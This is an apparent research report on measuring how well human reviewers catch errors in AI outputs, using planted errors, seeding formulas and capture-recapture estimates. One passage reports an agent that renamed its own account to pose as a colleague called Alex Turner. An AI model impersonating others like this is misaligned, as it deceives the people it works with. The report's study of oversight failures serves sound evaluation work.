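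Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. A reviewer can question an altered sentence, but can notice a deleted one only by knowing what the paper should contain. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the detection rate for omissions is unknown. But the seven misses suggest that a test made only of wrong statements would be too easy if real errors were often omissions. In the message queue, for example, an evaluator might plant wrong refund amounts when the AI system's most common error is failing to mention a fee.

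Litvak drew the errors evenly from different categories and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. The planted errors may also differ from real ones within a category. Another research group planted errors in papers from eight fields, and its best system caught 71.6% of them, close to Litvak's 71%. The similar rates don't show that either set resembles real errors, because both groups created the errors they planted.

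*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports results by error type and field. The researchers planted 357 errors, with roughly equal numbers of each type, in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table gives the detection rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model when it had detailed instructions for reviewing a paper.

| Type of planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
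| Citations | 18% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as typos and contradictions | 73% | 84% |
| All types | 61% | 81% |

The overall detection rate of 61% in astrophysics depends on the equal mix of error types. If half of the errors in real astrophysics papers were citation errors and the rest were evenly divided among the other types, the same detection rates for each type would give an overall rate of 47%. The benchmark rate would then be inflated by 14 percentage points, even if each planted error perfectly imitated a real one. The researchers acknowledge that their mix may not match the mix of natural errors.

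Citation errors were also much easier for the model in machine learning than in astrophysics, although the researchers used the same definitions in both fields. They judged that a reviewer with general knowledge of the field could spot 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. An evaluator who matches the share of citation errors could therefore still get the difficulty wrong.

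The severity labels have a similar limitation. The researchers graded severity within each error type, and they warn that the same label may not mean the same difficulty across types. A "subtle" general error could be a typo, while a "subtle" mathematical error could be a wrong sign in a minor term of an equation.

### What an evaluator can match

An evaluator can make planted faults more representative by basing them on known real ones. For the message queue, these could be errors that reviewers caught and errors that customers reported later. The evaluator can label each error by type, severity, and location in the message, and by whether it is something wrong or something missing. Planting errors in the same proportions would remove much of the inflation that comes from a convenient but unrealistic mix.

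To match the severity of planted and real faults, the evaluator needs to measure how hard they are to find, because people are poor judges of this for faults they planted themselves. The evaluator could try planted and known real errors on reviewers who won't take the test, then adjust the planted ones until this trial group catches similar shares of both. The number of faults in each item also matters, because if real messages rarely have more than one error, a planted message with four gives the reviewer extra chances to become suspicious.

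But a collection of known faults leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which are probably harder to find on average. Suppose 20 of 100 real errors are obvious and 80 are subtle, and the team knows only about the errors its reviewers caught. At the earlier detection rates, they caught 19 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, so 32% of the known errors are obvious. A test with that mix would give a detection rate of about 64.5%, when the true rate is 59%. Copying the known errors therefore reduces the inflation from 27 points to 5.5.

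The studies of real faults have the same gap, because even the best comparisons include only faults that somebody eventually found. Developers had already found and corrected the faults in Space, and Just and colleagues used only faults that a test could reproduce. Soh and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if another reader found it at the same screening, which leaves out cancers that every reader overlooked.

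A correction that relies on known faults can't fill this gap. Litvak considers using how often AI systems catch each type of planted error to estimate how common that type is among real errors. If they catch 10% of planted errors of some type, each real error of that type they find would count as ten. The method fails when they catch no planted errors of a type, because any number of real ones could go unnoticed.

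The same could happen in the message queue. Suppose the AI system also makes 20 errors of a kind that neither reviewers nor customers ever notice. The team has then caught 59 of 120 errors, or 49%, but the evaluator would have no reason to plant errors like those 20.

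## Planted errors in human review of AI outputs

Nobody appears to have measured whether the same people catch planted errors in AI outputs more often than errors an AI system makes on its own. The 45-point gap that Venkat and Anjali found was for automated checks. The evidence for human reviewers is indirect. In several studies, people reviewed AI outputs with known errors and mostly caught between a quarter and a half of them. Other studies describe the errors that AI systems make on their own, which can differ from planted ones in ways a reviewer might notice.

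A low detection rate can still be inflated. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors and 20% of the AI system's own errors, the rate measured with planted errors is twice their real detection rate.

### Physicians, exam proctors and programmers

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that four of the drafts contained errors and that the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies. The errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address them, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Yet 75%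 of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The score also depends on what counts as catching an error. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they edited 55% to 65%. In many of the edited drafts, they must have changed something else and left the error in place. If the message team's software counted every edited draft as a catch, it could report about twice the true detection rate.

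The physicians knew they were in a simulation, whereas *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes a blind test at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that people take at home. Human proctors review recordings of the exam together with alerts from an AI system, which looks for typing patterns that suggest a candidate is copying a text instead of composing one. Researchers attached fabricated alerts to specific moments in old sessions where nobody had cheated, then gave the sessions to the proctors as ordinary work. A proctor catches the planted error by rejecting the alert. The proctors rejected only half of the fabricated alerts, although they consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy measures. Those measures may cover quite different judgements, so the gap doesn't measure inflation, but it shows that a high score on one set of checks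 can reveal little about performance on another.

The proctors may reject even fewer of the detector's real mistakes. The researchers planted their alerts in sessions in which the detector had found nothing suspicious. The detector's own false alerts come from sessions with unusual typing, perhaps because the candidate paused for a long time and then typed a fluent sentence, so the recordings probably look more like cheating.

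Lee also reports that the proctors rejected 9% of genuine alerts, meaning those the detector had raised itself. If, for example, a quarter of the genuine alerts were wrong, the proctors could have caught at most 36% of the false ones (9 out of 25), even if every rejection was correct. If all the genuine alerts were right, the 9% would not show how proctors handle false alerts from the detector. An organisation that knew the share of wrong alerts could use this method to calculate the maximum possible value of its reviewers' real detection rate.

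The most detailed study concerns AI coding agents, which write and change code with little human involvement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and faulty in the other four. Two of the faulty tasks had a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

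Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which results were available. The rate varied widely from one defect to another.

| What the silent defect did | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Dropped people from a class list if they attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Kept the first status reading for a machine instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
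| Kept the first waiting-list request in the file instead of the earliest by date | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The detection rate would have been 22% with only the three hardest defects and 57% with only the three easiest. Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed such large differences when they piloted the tasks, which suggests that evaluators can't easily judge the difficulty of an error they have planted.

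The rate also rose during the study. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The increase remained when the researchers accounted for which tasks people had. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The first-round rate is probably the better guide to how these people would normally supervise an agent, and even that may be too high, given how many of the tasks were faulty.

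Task order may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, an evaluator who plants several errors in a row will get a higher detection rate than one who spreads them out, because one obvious error can alert reviewers to the next.

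### How a planted error can give itself away

None of these studies shows how often reviewers noticed signs that an error had been planted rather than the error itself. In text, the most likely sign is a contradiction. Suppose the message team also checks AI-written summaries of customer calls, and a customer has returned two lamps that cost £30 each.

| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Correct | The customer returned two lamps at £30 each. We owe her £60. |
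| Planted error | The customer returned three lamps at £30 each. We owe her £60. |
| The AI system's own error | The customer returned three lamps at £30 each. We owe her £90. |

The evaluator changed one word and left the total unchanged, so anyone who multiplies three by £30 can see that something is wrong. The AI system made the same mistake about the number of lamps but calculated the refund from the wrong number. Its summary is consistent, so a reviewer can find the error only by going back to the call.

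Suppose reviewers check the recording for 30% of summaries and always find the error when they do. When they read only the summary, they notice a contradiction half the time.

- They catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of the planted errors.
- They catch 30% of the AI system's own errors.

The score is inflated by 35 percentage points, and it mostly reflects how carefully people read rather than whether they check the source. The evaluator could remove the contradiction in this summary by changing £60 to £90. In a longer document, the wrong number might affect a table, a total and a recommendation, and the evaluator would have to change them all. AI systems do sometimes contradict themselves, though, so the aim is for planted errors to create contradictions about as often as real ones do.

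A planted error can also differ from the surrounding text in style, formatting or length. An inserted sentence may be blunter than the sentences around it or use British spelling in an American text. An amount the evaluator typed in may not be bold when the AI system bolds every other amount. If the evaluator always adds an invented policy to a finished draft, the test drafts will be longer than the rest. Using a language model to make the change doesn't necessarily remove these differences, as the model-written contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* showed.

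In code, a comment can reveal an edit. If an evaluator changes a comparison so that the program merges back-to-back classes, the comment above it may still describe them as staying separate. A model that had misunderstood the requirement would probably have written a comment with the same misunderstanding. Similarly, in the defect involving "HIIT" and "hiit", the code first merged the two tags correctly and then separated them again while sorting. A careful reader could notice such inconsistencies without looking at the requirements. We can't tell whether any of the six people who fixed the "HIIT" defect found it this way.

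The coding study shows how much a visible inconsistency could matter. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
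| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

Generic checks mostly failed because the code looked fine unless people tested the right case. An artifact would make something look wrong even without that test. If an artifact had alerted people in all 29 tasks where they made generic checks or none, and they had then fixed the defect, the detection rate would have been 80% instead of 39%. This is an upper limit, since people also overlook obvious things.

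Logs of an AI agent's actions are the hardest outputs to plant errors in, because every step depends on earlier ones. Suppose an evaluator adds a command at step 12 that deletes a file, but the agent opens the same file at step 20. A reviewer who notices this will know the deletion never happened. The added command also needs a plausible timestamp, a realistic delay before its result, and output in the same format as the rest of the log.

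Real errors in agent logs follow a different pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one example from other researchers, an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

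A contradiction in a log therefore doesn't by itself show that an error was planted. An error added to a finished log could be revealed by later steps that ignore it, whereas after a real error the agent usually carries on as if the mistake were true. A language model annotated the 95 runs, so the percentages are approximate, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

An evaluator can avoid much of this editing by planting the cause of an error and letting the AI system make the error. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is a study of this general kind, in which people supervised Operator, an AI agent that uses websites, in an experiment on manipulative web design. If a misleading button tricks an agent into buying insurance, the later steps follow from the purchase, and no one has to rewrite the log. The evaluator still has to check every run, because the agent won't always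 fall for the trick. The resulting errors also represent only mistakes caused by manipulation, not those caused by an agent's misunderstandings or careless assumptions.

### Evidence on the AI system's own errors

Studies of natural errors might provide the missing half of the comparison. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers removed all such errors from about 88% of the affected notes. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught only 25% to 35% of the errors in AI-drafted replies.

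The contrast between 88% and about 30% is better evidence that the kind of error affects detection than that its origin does, so it doesn't establish that people catch natural errors more often than planted ones. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a modern AI system can produce a fluent reply with bad advice. Reviewers who find errors in most notes also have good reason to expect more. The 7.8% includes only errors that somebody eventually found, and according to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to notice.

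Other researchers have catalogued natural errors without measuring how many of them reviewers miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI system that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. They rated 356 of 7,545 notes for wrongly included, omitted or invented content and for bias, and judged how much harm each error could do. An evaluator could use such a catalogue to choose realistic types and severities of error to plant. But it contains only errors that a physician noticed, so it can't provide the total number of errors needed to calculate a detection rate.

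*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), an OpenAI study of AI models that critique code, used both bugs that people had inserted into model-written code and bugs that had occurred naturally. The researchers knew what the inserted bugs were, so they could count how often human reviewers found them. The natural bugs came from code in which a person had already noticed a problem. This excludes bugs that people overlook, so the human detection rate on this set would probably be higher than the rate for natural bugs in general. Subtracting the rate on this set from the rate for inserted bugs would then understate inflation. The code also came from models that are now more than two years old, and today's models may make subtler mistakes.

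Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying naturally occurring failures in larger programs with current coding agents. Such a study would still lack an exact denominator for the detection rate, because even a panel of experts who spent days on each program could establish only a minimum number of failures.

### Trust and the reviewer's criterion

People who oversee AI systems may miss errors because they trust the system too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of this tendency.

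Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight. An overseer may miss an error because of low sensitivity or a high criterion for flagging one, and they argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. For instance, a short deadline might lower sensitivity, while a manager who complains about needless corrections might raise the criterion.

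To calculate either quantity, the evaluator needs to know which outputs are wrong, and Langer and colleagues point out that this is difficult for unfairness. Suppose an AI system shortlists 30% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women, because more of the men have a required qualification. The result is unfair if fairness means equal rates for both groups, but may be fair if it means treating equally qualified people alike. An evaluator who plants this as an unfair output will record a miss for any reviewer who applies the other standard, even if that reviewer is good at spotting unfairness as they understand it.

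Trust shifts the criterion by changing how many errors a reviewer expects. The formula for the ideal criterion uses p, the share of faulty items, but reviewers don't know p and have to rely on the share they expect. The table shows this effect for a reviewer with d′ = 2 who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Errors the reviewer expects | Criterion, c | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
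|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 outputs | −0.05 | 85% | 17% |
| 1 in 50 outputs | 0.8 | 58% | 4% |
| 1 in 200 outputs | 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

The detection rates in the table depend on the error rate the reviewer expects, not the true error rate. If a reviewer has come to expect one error in 200 outputs, and an update makes the system worse, the reviewer will keep missing 69% of the errors until experience changes that expectation. This differs from the low-prevalence effect only in that expectations can change before the actual frequency does, or fail to change when it does. Announcing a testing programme could therefore raise the detection rate before the evaluator plants any errors. If the announcement makes reviewers expect one error in 10 outputs instead of one in 50, the model predicts an increase from 58% to 85%.

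Trust can also reduce sensitivity, because people who trust a system may stop looking for evidence. Before the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining a system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

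Reviewers need to be able to interpret evidence as well as look for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether useful cues are available and whether the overseer can detect and interpret them. In most of the coding study's tasks where the defect survived, people never produced evidence of it, and in five of them they produced the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

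The Duolingo test is one of the few from which both sensitivity and criterion can be estimated. After proctors accepted half of the fabricated alerts, the company revised its guidelines to explain that an alert was only preliminary and to require proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Lee reports the rejection rates from before and after the change, which can be used to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

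| Guidelines | Fabricated alerts rejected | Genuine alerts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 9% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Revised | 71% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The criterion fell, so proctors became readier to reject any alert, including genuine ones. That change alone would have raised the rejection rate for genuine alerts to about 21%, but the rate rose only to 13%. The proctors seem to have also become better at telling false alerts from genuine ones, as one would expect if they spent more time looking at the video. This is weak evidence, because the company compared two consecutive studies rather than randomly assigned groups. Some of the genuine alerts may also have been wrong, in which case proctors were right to reject them.

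People outside specialist jobs may trust AI systems even more. Lee describes a Wharton study in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who consulted the assistant accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Compared with working alone, correct answers from the assistant raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. The implied detection rate of 20% may not apply to people whose job is to check AI outputs, because the participants were trying to answer questions rather than find the assistant's mistakes.

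Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test human oversight under the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect erroneous outputs and override them. They favour some combination, because checklists are cheap but may not show that oversight works, while such experiments require expertise and their results may not apply to other settings.

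A measured detection rate would be more informative than a ticked box, but an auditor will probably have to plant errors to get enough of them in a short session. A company whose reviewers rarely open the source documents could then do well if the planted errors contradict the surrounding text, and badly if they don't. The AI Act's requirement concerns the errors a system makes in use, so the auditor would also need to know how much the planted errors differ from that system's own.

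## Estimating the real detection rate from test results

An organisation can't work out how many real faults its reviewers missed from their detection rate on planted faults alone. Software engineers have had a formula for estimating that number since the 1970s, but it works only if people find planted and real faults equally often. Without that assumption, an organisation has to search for missed real faults, and even then it can usually only narrow the answer to a range.

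### Mills's error-seeding formula

In 1972, H. D. Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it, and using the share that testers found to estimate how many errors the program had to begin with. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method to a technique for counting wild animals. If an evaluator plants S faults, and reviewers find s of them along with n real ones, the estimate is

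real faults in total = n × S / s

The detection rate on planted faults is s / S, so the formula divides the number of real faults found by that rate. Suppose the message reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors and 18 real ones. The estimate is 18 × 50 / 45 = 20 real errors, which implies they missed 2. But if they catch 60% of real errors, there were 30, and they missed 12.

In general,

estimated total = true total × (detection rate on real faults / detection rate on planted faults)

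so the estimate is right only when inflation is zero. In the example, the estimated total is too low by a third, but the estimated number of missed errors is too low by a factor of six, and that is the number the manager needs.

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page, gives students a similar problem. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, so the formula estimates 300 real faults in total, of which 81 remain undetected. The page states that this estimate assumes the planted faults are representative of the real ones. If the testers had found only half of the real faults, another 219 would remain.

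Software engineers have disagreed about whether planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite a 1987 textbook by Musa and others, which argues that planted errors are much easier to find, while Andrews and colleagues found that errors planted by hand seemed harder. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Both planted and real errors ranged widely in difficulty, and the experimenters took this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The support is weak, because the two ranges could overlap even if one kind of error were harder to find on average.

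The same experiment also found that planted errors occasionally corrected real ones. An evaluator who changes the refund in a draft without checking that the original amount was right could do the same, and would then record a miss when the reviewers rightly approved the draft.

In the formula, n must also be a count of confirmed faults. If the message reviewers flagged 30 drafts but only 18 contained a real error, using n = 30 would give an estimate of 33 real errors instead of 20.

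### Sampling error

Even with no inflation, 45 catches out of 50 would not establish that the detection rate is exactly 90%, because the reviewers might have had a lucky month. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p on N test items, its limits are

[p + z² / 2N ± z √(p(1 − p) / N + z² / 4N²)] / (1 + z² / N)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the interval for a 90% detection rate in tests of three sizes.

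| Planted errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

An evaluator who divides 50 planted errors among five types will therefore learn little about any one type. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If the 50 errors were ten copies of each of five errors, a reviewer who recognised one would catch its copies too, and the true uncertainty would be greater than calculated.

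None of these intervals accounts for inflation. They describe how the score might have varied if the evaluator had planted other errors of the same kind. With the interval for 45 of 50, the seeding formula gives 19 to 23 real errors, which means 1 to 5 were missed. The correct number missed is 12, well outside that range. Planting 500 errors would be worse in one respect, because it would give the manager a narrower interval around the same wrong number.

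With small counts, a single catch can change the seeding estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a tester who finds 25 errors in a program with 80 original errors and 20 planted ones. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula correctly gives 80 original errors. If 6 are planted, it gives 63, and if 4 are, it gives 105.

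### Scores for individual reviewers

Managers often want to know which reviewers need help, but one reviewer's score rests on far fewer tests than the team's. Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether threat image projection (TIP) scores can distinguish between individual airport screeners. If the scores can, screeners who score best on even days should also score best on odd days.

| Screeners | Data used | Correlation between even and odd days |
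|---|---|---|
| 333 in cabin baggage | 1 month | 0.19 |
| 333 in cabin baggage | 7 months | 0.33 |
| 74 in checked baggage | 1 month | 0.70 |
| 74 in checked baggage | 6 months or more | above 0.9 |

Hofer and Schwaninger conclude that airports should pool data over time before judging individual screeners, but seven months of data was not enough for cabin baggage. One likely reason is a ceiling effect, since nearly all the cabin screeners had very high hit rates and their scores differed little. The checked-baggage tests were harder and used pre-combined images, whereas live projection may have given some cabin screeners easier tests than others.

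*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a much larger study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, estimates how many tests a screener needs for a reliable score. It analysed 1.2 million responses to projected threats by 728 cabin-baggage screeners at one European airport. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. On average, a screener needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

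The figures follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability R, a test k times as long has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

so doubling 125 tests to 250 would raise reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. The number of tests needed depends on how much the reviewers differ. At this airport, hit rates rose over the four years and the screeners became more alike, so the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last. To prevent this, Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

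A reliable score can still be inflated. If the tests are so easy that they add 30 percentage points to every reviewer's score, they will rank them just as consistently.

Estimation takes longer when tests are rare. If planted errors make up 0.5% of the drafts in the queue, reviewers must check 10,000 drafts to complete 50 tests. A reviewer who checks 200 drafts a day would see one test a day, and would need 214 working days to complete the 214 tests that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the airport. A team of ten such reviewers would complete 50 tests in a week. An organisation with few faults can therefore get a usable score for the team long before it can fairly compare individual reviewers.

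### Re-reviewing cleared items

An organisation can look for missed real faults by asking an expert to re-check a random sample of the items its reviewers cleared. Because these faults arose in ordinary work, the result doesn't depend on how closely injected faults resemble real ones.

The difficulty is that cleared items contain very few faults. Suppose the message team reviews 10,000 drafts, of which 50 (0.5%) have a real error, and misses 20 (40%) of those errors. An expert who re-checks 1,000 of the cleared drafts can expect to find about 2 missed errors. The sample is about a tenth of the cleared drafts, so each error found represents about ten. Finding 2 would therefore imply that the team missed 20 errors, and since it caught 30, its estimated detection rate would be 60%.

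But the sample could easily contain more or fewer than 2. The table assumes that the expert finds every error in the sample.

| Missed errors in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 75% |
| 2 | 29% | 20 | 60% |
| 3 | 19% | 30 | 50% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 40 or more | 43% or less |

About one time in eight, the expert would read 1,000 drafts and find no errors. When a random sample of N items contains no faults, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the share of faulty items is about 3 / N. Here that is 0.3%, or 30 missed errors among 10,000 cleared drafts, so the detection rate could be as low as 50%, and the result doesn't prove that the reviewers miss almost nothing. Re-checking a sample every month and pooling the results would narrow the range, as long as the AI system and the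 reviewers' habits stay roughly the same.

Experts also miss errors. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. If the expert finds 57% of the errors that the message team missed, the estimate will average about 11 missed errors instead of 20, and the team's detection rate will appear to be 72% instead of 60%. The expert may find an even smaller share, because one reader has already missed these errors. Only about one cleared draft in 500 contains an error, so the expert also has little reason to expect one.

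The evaluator can reduce this problem by mixing in drafts that the reviewers flagged, without telling the expert which ones were flagged. The expert then sees errors more often, and the evaluator learns what share of the known errors the expert catches. That share probably overstates how well the expert finds the errors the reviewers missed, since the known ones were easy enough for somebody to notice. Giving the expert more time and access to the customer's records would also help, because some errors can't be seen from the draft alone.

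### Two independent reviewers

A second approach doesn't require anyone to be an expert. Two people review the same items without seeing each other's decisions, and the evaluator compares the real faults they find. If the first finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The reasoning is the same as in Mills's formula, with the faults the first reviewer found in place of the planted ones. The second reviewer caught m of those n₁ faults, a detection rate of m / n₁. If the second reviewer catches the same share of all faults, the total is n₂ divided by that rate. Suppose each reviewer finds 60 faults and 36 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, so each reviewer has a detection rate of 60%.

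This removes the doubt about whether planted faults resemble real ones, but it assumes that a fault one reviewer catches is no easier for the other to catch than any other fault. When some faults are hard for everyone, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate of total faults is too low. When the reviewers look for different things, the lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* compares such reviewers to people fishing in different waters.

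The table shows both effects for 100 real errors, when each reviewer catches 60.

| How detection varies | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers catch 60% of every kind of error | 36 | 100 |
| Both catch 90% of the 50 easy errors and 30% of the 50 hard ones | 45 | 80 |
| One catches 90% of the 50 wrong amounts and 30% of the 50 wrong policies, and the other does the reverse | 27 | 133 |

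In the middle row, the reviewers together find 75 errors, so the estimate implies that 5 remain. In fact 25 remain, nearly all of them hard. The evaluator could correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 50 easy and 50 hard errors, but only if they can tell which errors are hard. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) describes a similar correction, which sorts faults by how many reviewers found them and uses past experience to improve the estimate. The correction worked in an experiment, although the reviewers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes.

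Briand and colleagues tested the approach on inspections of software requirements by professionals at NASA. The documents had known numbers of defects, which the researchers had not planted. They took the results of people who had inspected the same document separately, combined them into every possible team of a given size, and compared each team's estimate with the known total. The estimates were mostly too low, as expected if the inspectors tended to miss the same hard defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to recommend. With four or more, versions that allow defects to vary in difficulty had typical errors of 5% to 16%. The known totals could also be too low, since they included only defects that someone had found.

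Later work was somewhat more favourable to teams of two. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill, 1,000 times each. They asked whether the estimate would lead a manager to make the right decision about inspecting a document again, which is a less demanding test than getting the total right. The best method for two inspectors was Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers:

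(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Basing decisions on it was better than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. But a simulation can't show how much real reviewers' blind spots overlap. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, most of the software research had evaluated such methods, and experience of applying them was still needed. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, likewise held that the methods must be tested on naturally occurring defects before they are used in real projects.

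Low prevalence is a problem here too. Two reviewers who read the same 1,000 drafts will have only about 5 real errors to find. If each finds 3, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 3 errors when both found the same three, about 4 when they have two in common, 7 when they have one, and 15 when they have none. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue that intervals are preferable to single figures. With so few errors, the interval would be very wide. Double review is more useful where faults are common, or where an organisation already pays two people to read everything.

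### Reporting a range

None of these methods gives a precise detection rate for rare real faults. An organisation can still use its test result honestly by stating how far it might be from the truth. Let r be the detection rate on real faults divided by the rate on planted ones. Then

real detection rate = r × test detection rate

When r is 1, there is no inflation. The table shows what different values of r would mean for the message team, which caught 90% of the planted errors and 18 real ones.

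| r | Real detection rate | Real errors in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 22 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 25 | 7 |
| 0.67 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40 | 22 |

The manager should choose a range for r before seeing which values give a convenient estimate, and give the evidence for both ends. Results from other settings can suggest plausible values. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues caught 70% of planted cancers in the clinic and 88% in a test session, a ratio of 0.8. The automated checks that Venkat and Anjali audited caught natural errors at about half the rate of planted ones, a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio can exceed 1 when the planted faults are harder to catch than the real ones.

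Buser and colleagues provide a closer comparison for airports. They analysed both projected threats and 1,184 covert tests with real prohibited items in baggage. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect a relevant skill. But the screeners detected only 79% of the real items, below their hit rate on projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of actual threats. If a screener with that score detected 79% of them, r would be 0.88.

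That ratio depends on which covert tests the airport chose to run. The screeners' odds of detecting an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of their odds in the simplest ones, after allowing for factors such as the type of item. More complex tests would have lowered r, and so would a smuggler who hides a weapon more carefully than the airport's testers.

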